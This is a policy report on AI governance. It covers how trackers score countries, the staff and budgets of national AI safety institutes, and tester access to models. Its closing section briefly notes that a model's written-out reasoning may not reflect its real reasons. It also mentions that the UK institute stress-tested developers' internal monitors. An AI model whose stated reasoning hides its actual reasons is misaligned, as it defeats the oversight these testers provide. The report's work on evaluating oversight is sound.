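In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a programme under which members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. In its early years the programme had no independent checks and no real penalties for members that fell short.

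King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical firms. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American plants must report releasing, and adjusted for how harmful each chemical was. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join.

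This doesn't necessarily mean the pledge made anyone pollute more. Heavy polluters may have had more expensive problems to fix, and they had more to gain from a better reputation. The inventory also relies on companies' own reports and omits parts of the programme, such as emergency planning. The study is still a serious warning about voluntary commitments, because anyone who only counted members would have concluded that progress was steady.

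### Cybersecurity scores and households

Cybersecurity has a measure that resembles a scorecard for AI institutions, called the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups. They look at a country's policies, culture, education, laws and technical standards, and place it on a five-stage scale from "start-up" to "dynamic". More than 85 countries have been assessed, and the results help donors decide where to spend money.

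Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, argue that such scores can rise without people at home being any safer. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but in the household they imagine in Amman, a domestic worker may not know that the living-room camera streams to somebody's phone, or where to complain about it. They compared earlier fieldwork in Jordan with studies from Kenya, China and elsewhere. One Kenyan study, which surveyed 500 people, found that data protection rules existed but nobody enforced them.

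They also read 15 of the published country assessments, from Bhutan at the bottom of the scale to the United Kingdom and Switzerland near the top. Fourteen clearly described gaps in public awareness, and the fifteenth did so in part. Twelve, including Switzerland's, described the channels for reporting problems as little used, hard to reach or fragmented. None properly distinguished the person who controls a device in the home from the people it records. Affordability was a problem in many of the poorer countries but did not come up in the British or Swiss reports.

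This case has the weakest evidence of the five. Albayaydh and Flechais did not test statistically whether higher scores went with better conditions in households. They chose the 15 reports deliberately, used an AI system to do a first sort of the contents, and then checked its judgements themselves, without an independent second reader. Their paper gives the number of countries with clear affordability problems as nine in the text but seven in the table. The assessors did describe poor awareness and weak complaint channels in the text of their own reports, but anyone who looked only at the score would have missed these problems.

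### When formal commitments predicted practice

Some formal commitments matched real differences in practice. Countries with little torture were more likely to accept Article 21 than countries with a lot, and central bank laws went with lower inflation in industrial countries. Hathaway gives another example, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which limits how governments may restrict international payments. Simmons had found in earlier work that accepting it changed what governments did.

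In several of these cases, someone else could notice a broken promise and punish it. Compliance with Article VIII is easy to check, and a government that breaks it risks putting off international business. Article 21 exposes a government to complaints. Treaties also seem to lead to court cases. Simmons cites research by Dancy and Sikkink linking specific treaty commitments to more domestic human rights litigation, and by Kim and Sikkink linking such litigation to better treatment. Early Responsible Care members faced much less risk of this kind. Central bank laws fit the pattern only if courts, legislatures or the press in rich countries made them harder to ignore, which Cukierman and colleagues did not test.

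The formal measures of business regulation and cybersecurity failed in a similar way, because the scorers mostly asked people who knew the rules or ran the institutions. Managers and household members had different information. For AI oversight, the equivalent would be to ask the government whether it has a testing agreement, and also to ask the people who test models what a developer let them see.

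These cases probably exaggerate how often formal commitments fail, because scholars tend to write more about surprising gaps between promise and practice than about laws that everyone obeys. The cases are better evidence of what can go wrong with AI commitments, and of what to check, than of how often those commitments will fail.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Responsible Care is the closest parallel to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. In both, firms with reputations at stake make promises through a collective scheme with no legal penalties. But the chemical industry had hundreds of firms, many of them outside the scheme, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Most of the leading AI developers have signed some commitment, which leaves few non-signatories for a similar comparison. AI companies also have no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory,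 which measured every plant the same way whether or not its owner had made a pledge.

Human rights treaties are a looser parallel for AI safety institutes. A government that joins the Convention against Torture promises to restrain its own police and soldiers, and it may have reasons to break that promise. Governments set up AI safety institutes mostly to learn about private companies, and they may badly want that information, if only for national security. An institute can still be weak because it lacks money or legal power, even if nobody meant it as a façade.

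Summit declarations are more like treaties, except that many signatories have little to comply with. A ban on torture covers something any government could do, but only a few governments have a frontier AI developer within their borders. For the others, endorsing a declaration about advanced AI requires little and is little evidence of what they would do if they had such a developer.

The central bank study offers little reassurance about the institutes, even though most members of their international network are rich countries, where the law was a good guide to practice. Cukierman and colleagues scored laws that set out who could dismiss a governor and who had the last word on policy. The British and American institutes have no comparable legal powers over developers, so such a study would have little to score. The turnover of governors may be more useful to borrow. Outsiders can easily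 see how long an institute's directors last and how long the post stays empty, as it was at the US institute in November 2026. The later research on inflation is a reason not to rely on these measures alone, and a director could also stay for a long time by avoiding conflict.

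## What do AI governance trackers score?

Several governance trackers publish their codebooks, the rules for awarding points. Readers can use these to check how much a tracker relies on count measures rather than capacity measures.

Three of the main trackers of government action score or grade countries. The most detailed is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the report that found countries further ahead on institutions than on evaluation. It grades 24 countries in 22 areas on five tiers, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranks 40 countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring for a human rights-based index of 135 countries.

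The other trackers mainly count or collect laws and policies. The policy chapter of Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* tallies laws, strategies and hearings. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of national AI policies. A research project at Georgetown University runs AGORA, an archive of AI laws and similar documents.

| Tracker | One unit | Who codes it | From what | How scores combine |
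|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | A yes or no on one of 130 indicators | The report's researchers | Laws, official notices, membership lists, company reports | Rules turn the answers into a tier for each area; no overall score |
| AGILE Index | A score from 0 to 100 on one of 43 indicators | The index's own team | Public documents, opinion surveys, research and code databases | Averages of indicators, then of dimensions, then of four pillars |
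| Global Index on Responsible AI | A policy document, government programme or civil society project on one topic | Researchers in each country, then three layers of reviewers | Public documents in the original language, plus outside datasets | Points, then weighted averages, then a deduction for government misuse of AI |
| Stanford HAI | A strategy, law, regulation or hearing witness | The AI Index team and the makers of other databases | Legislative, regulatory and hearing records | Simple totals |
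| OECD database | A policy initiative | National officials and OECD staff | Mostly governments' own information | No score |
| AGORA | A document | One editor, with a second to check | Texts of laws, policies and pledges | No score |

Counts drawn from AGORA depend heavily on what it treats as one record. It has a single record for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced in Seoul and sixteen companies signed. The record lists their status as proposed but "not yet enacted", which suits a bill better than a voluntary promise. Its copy of the text dates from September 2024, so it omits the organisations that joined just before the Paris summit. These details matter to somebody counting records, but not much to somebody reading the commitments, because the record includes the full wording.

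Stanford HAI says its data on national strategies show "policy intent rather than actual progress", and warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. American federal agencies issued 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016, but federal policy turned towards deregulation that year, so the total doesn't show whether oversight became tighter or looser. Stanford HAI also adds up public spending, including about $20.4 billion in American contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, but this covers AI in general, not oversight bodies.

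When two trackers agree, they may be repeating the same evidence. Stanford HAI takes its data on strategies from the consultancy Oxford Insights and its data on G20 laws from Digital Policy Alert. The World Internet Conference lists the OECD database as a source for five indicators, including whether a country has a national strategy and a coordinating body. Yi Zeng, the chief scientist of the AGILE Index, also co-led the World Internet Conference's work.

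The organizations that produce a tracker can also have a stake in its results. Beijing institutes produced the 2025 AGILE Index with Chinese government funding, and it ranked China first and the United States second. This doesn't prove bias, and others can check the scoring against the published rules. The United States lost first place mainly because it had repealed a single executive order on AI safety.

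### Existence, resources and use

The indicators in these codebooks fall into three groups. Some record that something exists, such as a law, an institute, a membership or a signature. Others record resources, meaning money, training for the people who govern AI, or testing tools. The rest record use, such as a penalty, a test result or an emergency exercise. The table sorts all 130 indicators of the World Internet Conference and the 13 that the AGILE Index lists under "AI Governance Instruments", its pillar on what governments have set up.

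| Indicators | Something exists | Something has resources | Something has been used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation (29) | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Technical safety and evaluation (22) | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Verification and compliance (18) | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Monitoring, warning and response (18) | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Accountability and ecosystem (23) | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Coordination and capacity building (20) | 9 | 3 | 8 |
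| **World Internet Conference, total (130)** | **73 (56%)** | **9 (7%)** | **48 (37%)** |
| **AGILE governance instruments (13)** | **13 (100%)** | **0** | **0** |

More than a third of the World Internet Conference's indicators record use, so its grades are more than a count of institutions. Use here includes publishing safety research, updating a dataset and hosting a conference. Only about a dozen indicators concern an authority that investigates, inspects, penalises or restricts AI products or companies.

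The main gap is in the nine indicators on resources. Two cover government funding, three cover training or help for other countries, and four cover testing tools, datasets or platforms. None records how many staff an overseer has or what its testers can see when they examine a model.

Some of the sorting required judgement. A stricter reader could count testing tools as existence rather than resources, which would cut the resources group from nine to five. A company's transparency report could count as use instead of existence. These changes would move the percentages by a few points, but resources would remain a small share.

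The AGILE result is starker. Its only indicator on governance bodies is whether a country has established or designated one, which makes up a seventh of its pillar and one twenty-eighth of the whole index. Four indicators concern the national strategy, including whether it mentions training and whether it has an ethical component. All 40 countries have published a strategy, so the indicator for having one gives them all 100 points and doesn't distinguish capable governments from the rest. Signatures count directly toward the score, because the measure of international engagement draws on nine declarations and meetings, including the Bletchley Declaration and the first meeting of the network of safety institutes. A country's work on international standards could be counted as a form of use, which would make the split 12 to 1.

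Another AGILE pillar, "AI Governance Effectiveness", includes indicators such as public trust in AI, the share of older people who use the internet, and contributions to open-source code. Despite the pillar's name, none of these indicators covers anything an overseer did. Zeng and colleagues present the index as a picture of "national AI governance capacity", but it is better evidence of which governance documents and bodies a country has, the size of its AI sector, and the attitudes of its public.

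### How a country rises a tier

The World Internet Conference puts its indicators on budgets, inspections and corrective action in area 1.3, which covers organisation, resources and implementation. Researchers answer seven questions about each country. Five cover whether it has a permanent AI governance body or dedicated position, mandatory rules for the government's own use of AI, a public budget for AI governance, a public register of government AI systems, and an AI training programme for civil servants. The other two cover whether an audit or oversight body has published an inspection report since 2024, and whether public records show that the government acted on the recommendations.

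The country then gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets:

- Tier D: no body or position, no mandatory rules and no register.
- Tier C: at least one of those three.
- Tier B: a body or position, plus rules, a budget, a register or training.
- Tier A: a body or position and mandatory rules, plus a budget, a register, training or an inspection report.
- Tier S: a body or position, mandatory rules, a budget, an inspection report and corrective action.

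A government with none of these things scores D. It rises to C if it appoints one official to a dedicated AI governance post, to B if it then starts a training course for civil servants, and to A if it then issues binding rules for its departments. The report's charts group A with S as "relatively stable arrangements", but at this point the government may have no dedicated budget, and nobody has inspected anything. Rising from A to S is much harder, because the government must publish a budget, undergo an inspection and show that it corrected what the inspectors found.

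The indicator on corrective action deserves particular credit because it measures whether inspections lead to changes. However, the inspections in this area are of the government's own AI, so a country could earn an S here without being able to inspect a developer. The budget indicator covers funding for safety institutes, but only as a yes or no, so the American and British institutes would get the same answer despite their very different budgets.

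The rule also penalises unusual arrangements. A government that funds AI governance, inspects its own systems and fixes the problems it finds, but has no permanent body or dedicated post, can't score above a C. If it also has no mandatory rules or register, it gets a D.

In 17 of the 22 areas, however, a country can't reach tier A without some record of activity. On laws, for example, dedicated rules earn a B, but an A requires an investigation or a penalty concerning a specific product. The results are therefore more informative than a tally of laws. About two-thirds of the countries reached S or A for setting and updating standards, but only about a fifth did so for controlling how companies deploy AI.

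Budgets count for much less. No area requires evidence of a budget for tier A, and only two require it for tier S. Safety institutes don't count for much either. In the area on regulatory coordination, a country whose only relevant body is an institute gets a C, whether the institute has five technical staff or a hundred. This sensibly limits the credit for creating an institute, but it also means that a country gets no extra credit in that area for strengthening one.

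### What a budget is worth in the Global Index

The Global Index on Responsible AI gives each country up to 22 points on each of 17 policy topics, such as safety and security or public procurement. Policy documents can earn up to 16 of these points, and government programmes up to 6. Up to 12 of the 16 depend on the type of document, with 12 for the highest-scoring types, 7 for a guideline, and 1 for a draft. The other four depend on how widely the document applies, whether the government consulted anyone, how fully the document covers the topic, and how it will be put into practice.

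For most policies and strategies, that last point is the average of four yes-or-no answers about whether there is an implementing body, an implementation plan, a budget and monitoring. A budget therefore adds at most a quarter of a point out of 22. For laws, the researchers don't record a budget at all. Each government programme adds two points whatever its size, up to three programmes, so even a small additional programme adds at least eight times as much as a strategy's budget.

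Legal force also has a modest effect on scores. When a type of document can be binding or non-binding, the binding version earns one extra point. African Wireless Communications (2026) reported that, among cases in which a policy document covered a topic, 78% were non-binding in Global South countries, compared with 42% in the Global North. This difference is much less visible in the index's scores than in the data it collects.

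Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't directly assess whether policies work. The current edition goes further than the first, which judged policy documents mainly by whether they existed and could be enforced. It also includes a rare measure of government conduct. If researchers find a documented case of a government using AI in a way that poses an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, the country loses 4% of its score, rising to 10% for four or more cases. Thirty-five countries lost points this way. But this penalty measures restraint in governments' own use of AI, and a government could have a clean record without being able to oversee a company.

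### Grading the text of a policy

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that considers the overseer's resources separately. Evaluators first set a cut-off date and list a country's official laws, strategies, mandates and budget commitments. They then score each item in a long rubric from 1 to 5 and cite the provision that justifies the score.

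The rubric has 25 criteria in five categories. One criterion, institutional capacity and authority, covers whether the responsible body has a clear mandate, suitable powers, staff, expertise, stable funding and independence. Another covers whether the policy allows for administrative costs, technical infrastructure and workforce needs.

On expertise, for example, a body scores 1 if a proper search of the documents finds nothing about its expertise. A strategy that says the regulator needs skilled people but commits nobody to providing them would earn a 2. A concrete but incomplete commitment would earn a 3, and clear provisions explaining how the body will get its experts would earn a 4. A 5 requires full detail, including who is responsible and what procedure they must follow.

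All of these scores are for written policy, not practice. In the category "Effectiveness and Feasibility", Prabhakar and colleagues use "effectiveness" to mean how well a policy is designed and how ready it is to be carried out. The closest item to a measure of practice is a budget commitment, which is still a plan to spend. If an institute's experts left, as people have left the American one, its grade would stay the same until somebody changed the documents. Prabhakar and colleagues also point out that a body can work well without detailed published rules, so a grade can also be too low.

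The method scores legal force separately from detail, which many counts combine. In a worked example on legal force alone, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI law each score 5, while Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance scores 2. The guidance could still score higher than either law on clarity. Nobody has yet published scores for a country's full set of policies, so we don't know whether different evaluators would agree or whether countries with high scores have strong overseers. Institutional capacity would also make up only about 3% of a country's total under the default weights, because it is one of six criteria in one of five categories.

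### What trackers do with missing information

An index can only score what its researchers can find. Governments publicise new laws and institutes, but often don't publish how many technical staff an oversight body has, what it spends on testing or what access developers give it. This may be one reason so few indicators cover resources. Any index that did cover them would have to decide how to handle many missing values.

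Suppose that a country scores 80 out of 100 on two items about its rules and publishes nothing about two items on staff and spending. Its average depends on how the index treats the blanks:

| Treatment of the two blanks | Country's average |
|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 40 |
| Use the average of similar countries (here, 50) | 65 |
| Use the country's average on the other items | 80 |
| Leave them out, and report that only half the items have a score | 80 |

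The World Internet Conference comes closest to counting blanks as zero. A "No" in its data means researchers found no evidence in the listed sources, so the arrangement may still exist, as the report notes. The tier rules treat arrangements that researchers didn't find the same as ones that don't exist. This penalizes secretive governments, but it gives no credit for capacity that nobody can see.

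The Global Index draws on 15 outside datasets and fills gaps in them with the average of similar countries, usually from the same region and income group. Coverage is about 96% overall, but Palestine lacks data for eight of the 15 and Kosovo for seven, so their scores on those items mostly reflect other countries' data.

When a country's data is missing, the AGILE Index uses the previous year's figure, adjusted for average growth across countries. If there is no previous figure, it uses the country's own scores on related items. Applying this second method to staff and spending would assume that a country with good rules also has good resources. That assumption fails in cases of decoupling, where a country has good rules but lacks the resources to match, so an index that used this method would hide those cases.

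Prabhakar and colleagues leave blanks out of the average, which comes to the same 80, but they also require evaluators to report how much of the rubric they could score, so readers can see that the figure rests on half the evidence. They distinguish between items that a thorough search shows are absent and items that are "not scorable" because the documents are unavailable or nobody can read them reliably. This is the most honest of the four treatments, although it still lets a government avoid a low score by publishing nothing.

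Missing evidence can also work in a government's favour. In the Global Index, a government gets no points for a policy that researchers can't find, but it also loses none for a misuse of AI that they can't find. Adeleke and colleagues note that evidence of misuse may be harder to get where civil society is weak or access to information is restricted. A secretive government could therefore miss out on points for its policies but avoid deductions for misuse, while an open one with an active press could earn the points and take the deductions.

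Richer countries tend to score better on both the AGILE Index and the World Internet Conference's assessment. Their governments may have more capacity, but they may also publish more documents and keep better websites. Without separate figures for staff and spending, readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from capacity and how much from better documentation.

Even public information may not count. The World Internet Conference uses news coverage only as a lead and bases its judgements on primary sources such as laws and official notices. This protects it from bad reporting, but journalists revealed the departures from the American institute, and an assessor following the rule would need an official document to confirm them. The NSA's classified testing would leave no record that the assessor could use.

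## Does a new safety institute bring expert staff and money?

Some new institutes bring both expert staff and money, but for most countries outsiders can't tell. The main trackers don't record an overseer's staff numbers or spending, so anyone who wants these figures has to collect them from budget documents, official websites and job adverts. The table covers the ten members of the international network, with the AI Office representing the EU. "None found" means no dependable public figure is easy to find, though the government may still have released one.

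| Body | Founded | Host | All staff | Technical staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Cabinet Office, from July 2026 | About 200 (June 2026) | Over 100 (July 2026) | £60m planned for 2026–27 |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None found | None found | Up to $10m for fiscal year 2026 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 | None found | None found |
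| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Over 125 (August 2026) | None found | €46.5m to set it up (2024) |
| Singapore | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | None found | None found | About S$10m a year |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None found | None found | C$50m over five years (announced 2024) |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None found | None found | None found |
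| France | January 2025 | Several existing bodies, jointly | None found | None found | None found |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None found | None found | About A$30m (announced 2025) |
| Kenya | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Only the UK institute has a clear public figure for technical staff, the people who can test a model. That figure, "over 100", comes from the annual report to Parliament by DSIT (2026), the science department that used to house the institute. *Director AISI*, the Civil Service's advert for the institute's top job, lists a total staff of about 200. Because "over 100" is only a minimum, the institute could gain or lose dozens of specialists and the wording could stay the same.

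The EU figure comes from the Commission's website. Japan's comes from published descriptions of its institute, not an official headcount, and the Japanese government has said it will double the number. Because so many figures are missing, the average budget and staffing that *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* gives for the network are hard to check.

### Why the figures resist comparison

The amount a government announces may differ from the amount the legislature approves and the amount an institute spends. The Canadian and Australian figures are announcements, the American figure is a ceiling that Congress set, and the British figure is a plan. When DSIT (2025) published that plan, it warned that the figures were a guide and would "not necessarily reconcile" with actual spending. The department's accounts show total spending of £15.5 billion for 2025–26, but the summary chart has no separate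 entry for the institute, so planned spending is the easiest figure to find even for the best-documented institute.

Countries can also rank differently when their funding totals are divided by the number of years they cover. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (September 2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared the funding that governments had announced for their institutes. The United States had the smallest total, behind the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore, but its annual funding was "middling at best". The group had no duration for the EU's money and assumed five years, so the AI Office's €46.5 million became €9.3 million a year. If the office spent it all in its first year, the annual figure would be five times as high.

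Staff numbers are also hard to interpret, because some institutes are new names for existing teams. Singapore gave the title to a research centre that already had a government grant from 2022. France linked several bodies, including the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE, without creating a new legal entity. Each country added one to the count of institutes without necessarily hiring anyone new. The EU AI Office did hire, but only one of its six units works specifically on AI safety, so its 125 staff aren't all comparable with the UK institute's 200.

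Readers can also mistake a national AI budget for an institute's budget. South Korea's government put 10.1 trillion won towards AI in 2026, but this pays for national AI policy as a whole and doesn't show what its institute receives. India announced an institute in January 2025, though it isn't a member of the network. The closest budget line, for "safe and trusted AI", gets about 0.2% of the country's AI programme budget, and the institute's share of that line is unclear.

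### The US institute under three names

The Commerce Department created the US institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Its first budget was at most $10 million. The Center for AI Policy complained that the budget was too small and that the institute worked in a leaky building.

Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. News reports that month warned that the institute could lose many staff in planned layoffs at NIST, because many were new and still on probation. There is no reliable public figure for how many people it lost.

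In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. NIST (2025) said the centre would stay within the agency, so its purpose changed more than its place in government. Mitchell (2026) reports that Lutnick complained at the time about regulation "under the guise of national security".

The centre's budget hardly changed. In January 2026 Congress agreed that "up to $10,000,000" of NIST's money could go to the centre, according to text quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. That money was part of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, and NIST's whole budget was $1.85 billion, so the centre could receive at most about 0.5% of the agency's budget. By April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) was describing the ceiling as $10 million "allocated" to the centre. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the operating budget at $15 million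 because it included a loan from a federal technology fund. A tracker could therefore record the budget as up to $10 million, $10 million or $15 million, and cite a respectable source for each.

Later that month, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Mitchell's sources said the department changed its mind before Burns had finished the hiring process, while ABC News reported that it hired and fired him. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, but the department did not cite the dispute as a reason for the switch.

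Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cited a department official who said the job had always been interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but still hadn't by early November. By then, two White House officials had also gained a role in running the centre. Lutnick had invited them to co-manage it around April, according to the account Reuters relayed.

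Politicians from both parties wanted to give the centre more money. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In July 2026 he proposed an amendment to provide that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the amendment, FedScoop reported. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had also asked for it to get more money and support.

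A count of institutes would have missed all of this:

| Date | What changed | Institutes counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department creates the institute | 1 |
| 2024 | It gets a first budget of at most $10m | 1 |
| February 2025 | Its first director leaves | 1 |
| June 2025 | It becomes CAISI | 1 |
| January 2026 | Congress sets a ceiling of $10m | 1 |
| April 2026 | One director is out within days and another starts | 1 |
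| July 2026 | The new director resigns | 1 |
| By October 2026 | It becomes CAISSI | 1 |

The flat line happens to be about right for money, since the funding ceiling was the same in 2026 as in 2024, but it doesn't measure leadership or staffing. A tally that searched for the words "AI safety institute" would have made the opposite mistake, dropping to zero in June 2025 although the same body kept working. That body is still active, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks.

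### How the UK institute grew

The UK institute is the best evidence that a new body can become capable. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding, and became an institute that November. The government planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026. The institute also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares these with other researchers, so they shouldn't count as part of its budget.

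Until recently, the plan was for the AI Security Institute to stop growing. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough "to maintain current operations", but it was 9% less than the year before, even before adjusting for inflation. The institute's website continued to advertise £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced an extra £120 million in October. If the government spread this evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute would have about £100 million a year. Over a longer period, the annual increase would be smaller.

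Money alone would not have brought in the staff, because civil service hiring is slow. Departments normally have to fill jobs through open competition, but the specialists the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission, which polices fair hiring, can by law exempt a job from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a new method, called class approvals, that it tried with the institute from 2024. The institute could hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still faced several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results, then raised the number of exemptions and offered the same method to other organisations.

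The commission has an interest in presenting this as a success, and its account doesn't say how many people the institute hired this way or how long they stayed. The exemptions are for fixed periods, so the institute may have to replace some of its experts regularly. The account is still useful because it describes a hiring obstacle that a budget figure would not reveal. A government that copied the British budget but kept its usual hiring rules might struggle to hire the right people.

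Pay was another obstacle. According to an advert from the AI Security Institute, its technical staff get a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and at least one of its research jobs was outside the standard pay scale for government technologists. The institute can also sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, though other roles have stricter rules. Salaries are still lower than in industry (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Some people evidently accept less for the chance to influence policy or work on unreleased models. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, emphasised its unusually direct route from research to policy, though he was encouraging people to apply.

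Other organisations' use of the institute's tools is better evidence of its skill than its own publicity. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its testing platform, Inspect. They could have built or chosen another tool, which suggests that Inspect is good. But Inspect also has the advantage of being free and coming from a respected government body, and using it well still takes skilled testers.

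The UK institute has also had a lot of upheaval. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior post in the science department, and Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. In July 2026 the government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as set out in its *Machinery of Government changes*. In August Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back to a vice-chair role at the end of September for personal reasons, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. The institute's careers page now lists Irving and Yarin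 Gal, who was a research director, as former staff.

A count would not show any of these changes in Britain either. Unlike its American counterpart, the UK institute had about 200 staff and several years of planned funding to carry it through them. It is harder to judge whether it can replace its senior scientists. The institute said on its home page that it was "scaling quickly", but it listed no open technical roles on its careers page, which could mean a hiring freeze or just a gap between recruitment rounds.

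Britain's success may be hard to repeat. Its institute had strong backing from the prime minister's office from the start, and it could recruit in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. This one case shows that a new institute can acquire expert staff and money, but not that most do.

### How the institutes compare in size with AI developers

The companies have far more money than the institutes. OpenAI announced $40 billion of new funding in March 2025, about 500 times the UK institute's planned annual budget. Under the October 2026 budget package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than three times what the government planned to give the institute for the year, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

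The imbalance matters most for recruitment, since overseers and developers want many of the same people. A developer could easily afford to hire ten of the institute's best researchers, and the institute couldn't match the offers.

Comparing an institute's headcount with a company's is weaker evidence of whether the institute can do its job. Testing a finished model takes fewer people than building one, just as a bank's auditors need fewer staff than the bank. How many testers are enough depends on how many models they have to examine and how thoroughly. As an invented example, suppose 50 of the institute's technical staff each spend 46 weeks a year on testing, for a total of 2,300 person-weeks. They could examine about 76 models a year if each test takes five people six weeks, but only about 12 if each takes 15 people 12 weeks. So neither the headcount nor a company's size is enough to show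 whether the institute has enough testers.

The ratio also leaves out legal power. An office with 125 staff that can fine companies may have more influence than a much larger research team without that power.

The number of tests is also a poor measure of resources. DSIT said that the UK institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The US institute, on a far smaller budget, had a total of more than 40 evaluations. These figures don't show which institute did more testing, because the UK figure counts models and the US figure counts evaluations.

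### How far the rankings agree

If existence is the measure, every member of the network ties for first place. A ranking by technical staff is impossible, because only the UK institute has a public figure. Total staff and annual budgets allow a partial ranking:

| Body | Existence | Total staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Joint 1st | 1st (about 200) | 1st (about $80m) |
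| EU AI Office | Joint 1st | 2nd (over 125) | No annual figure |
| United States | Joint 1st | No figure | 2nd (up to $10m) |
| Singapore | Joint 1st | No figure | Joint 3rd (about $7–8m) |
| Canada | Joint 1st | No figure | Joint 3rd (about $7–8m) |
| Japan | Joint 1st | 3rd (about 23) | No figure |

The UK is first on both staff and budget, but no other body has a figure in both columns, so it is unclear whether the two rankings agree in general. The EU's budget rank depends on how many years the €46.5 million covers, which is missing. If it covered one year, the AI Office would also be second on budget. If it covered five, the office would be about level with the United States.

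Every member ties when ranked by whether it has an institute, so that ranking can't match or contradict either of the others. Checking whether members have more experts and money than countries outside the network would require figures for those countries, including any experts in their ordinary regulators and security agencies.

The institutes being counted have very unequal budgets. The four countries with a usable annual figure have about $105 million a year in total, and the UK has roughly three-quarters of it. The UK and US institutes are the same age, so the gap between their budgets isn't just because one has had longer to grow.

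Even people who know the field can overstate the number of institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up organisations like the UK's and link to the government's 2024 announcement of the network. But the UK was one of the ten countries in that announcement, and some of the others had not yet created an institute.

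## Does an announced evaluation mean that the tester had real access?

An announced evaluation can mean anything from sending questions to a public chatbot to working for weeks with a developer's internal systems. This matters because an overseer's staff and money are of little use if it can't examine the models. Bloomberg describes the UK institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026), but in September 2026 Anthropic launched a major model without letting the institute test it first.

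### What testers can see

| Access | What testers can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model as any customer can | Whether a refusal comes from a safeguard or a lack of skill |
| Reduced safeguards | See what the model can do when filters don't block it | Why the model acts as it does |
| Visible reasoning | Read the steps that the model writes out before it acts | Whether those steps are the real reasons |
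| Internal documents | Compare their results with the developer's own tests and plans | Anything the developer didn't record or share |
| Model weights | Retrain the model and examine its inner workings | How the developer's filters and monitors perform in public use |

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Testers can have several of these kinds of access at once, and some arrangements are not covered by the table. For example, the AI Security Institute has stress-tested the monitors that AI companies use internally.

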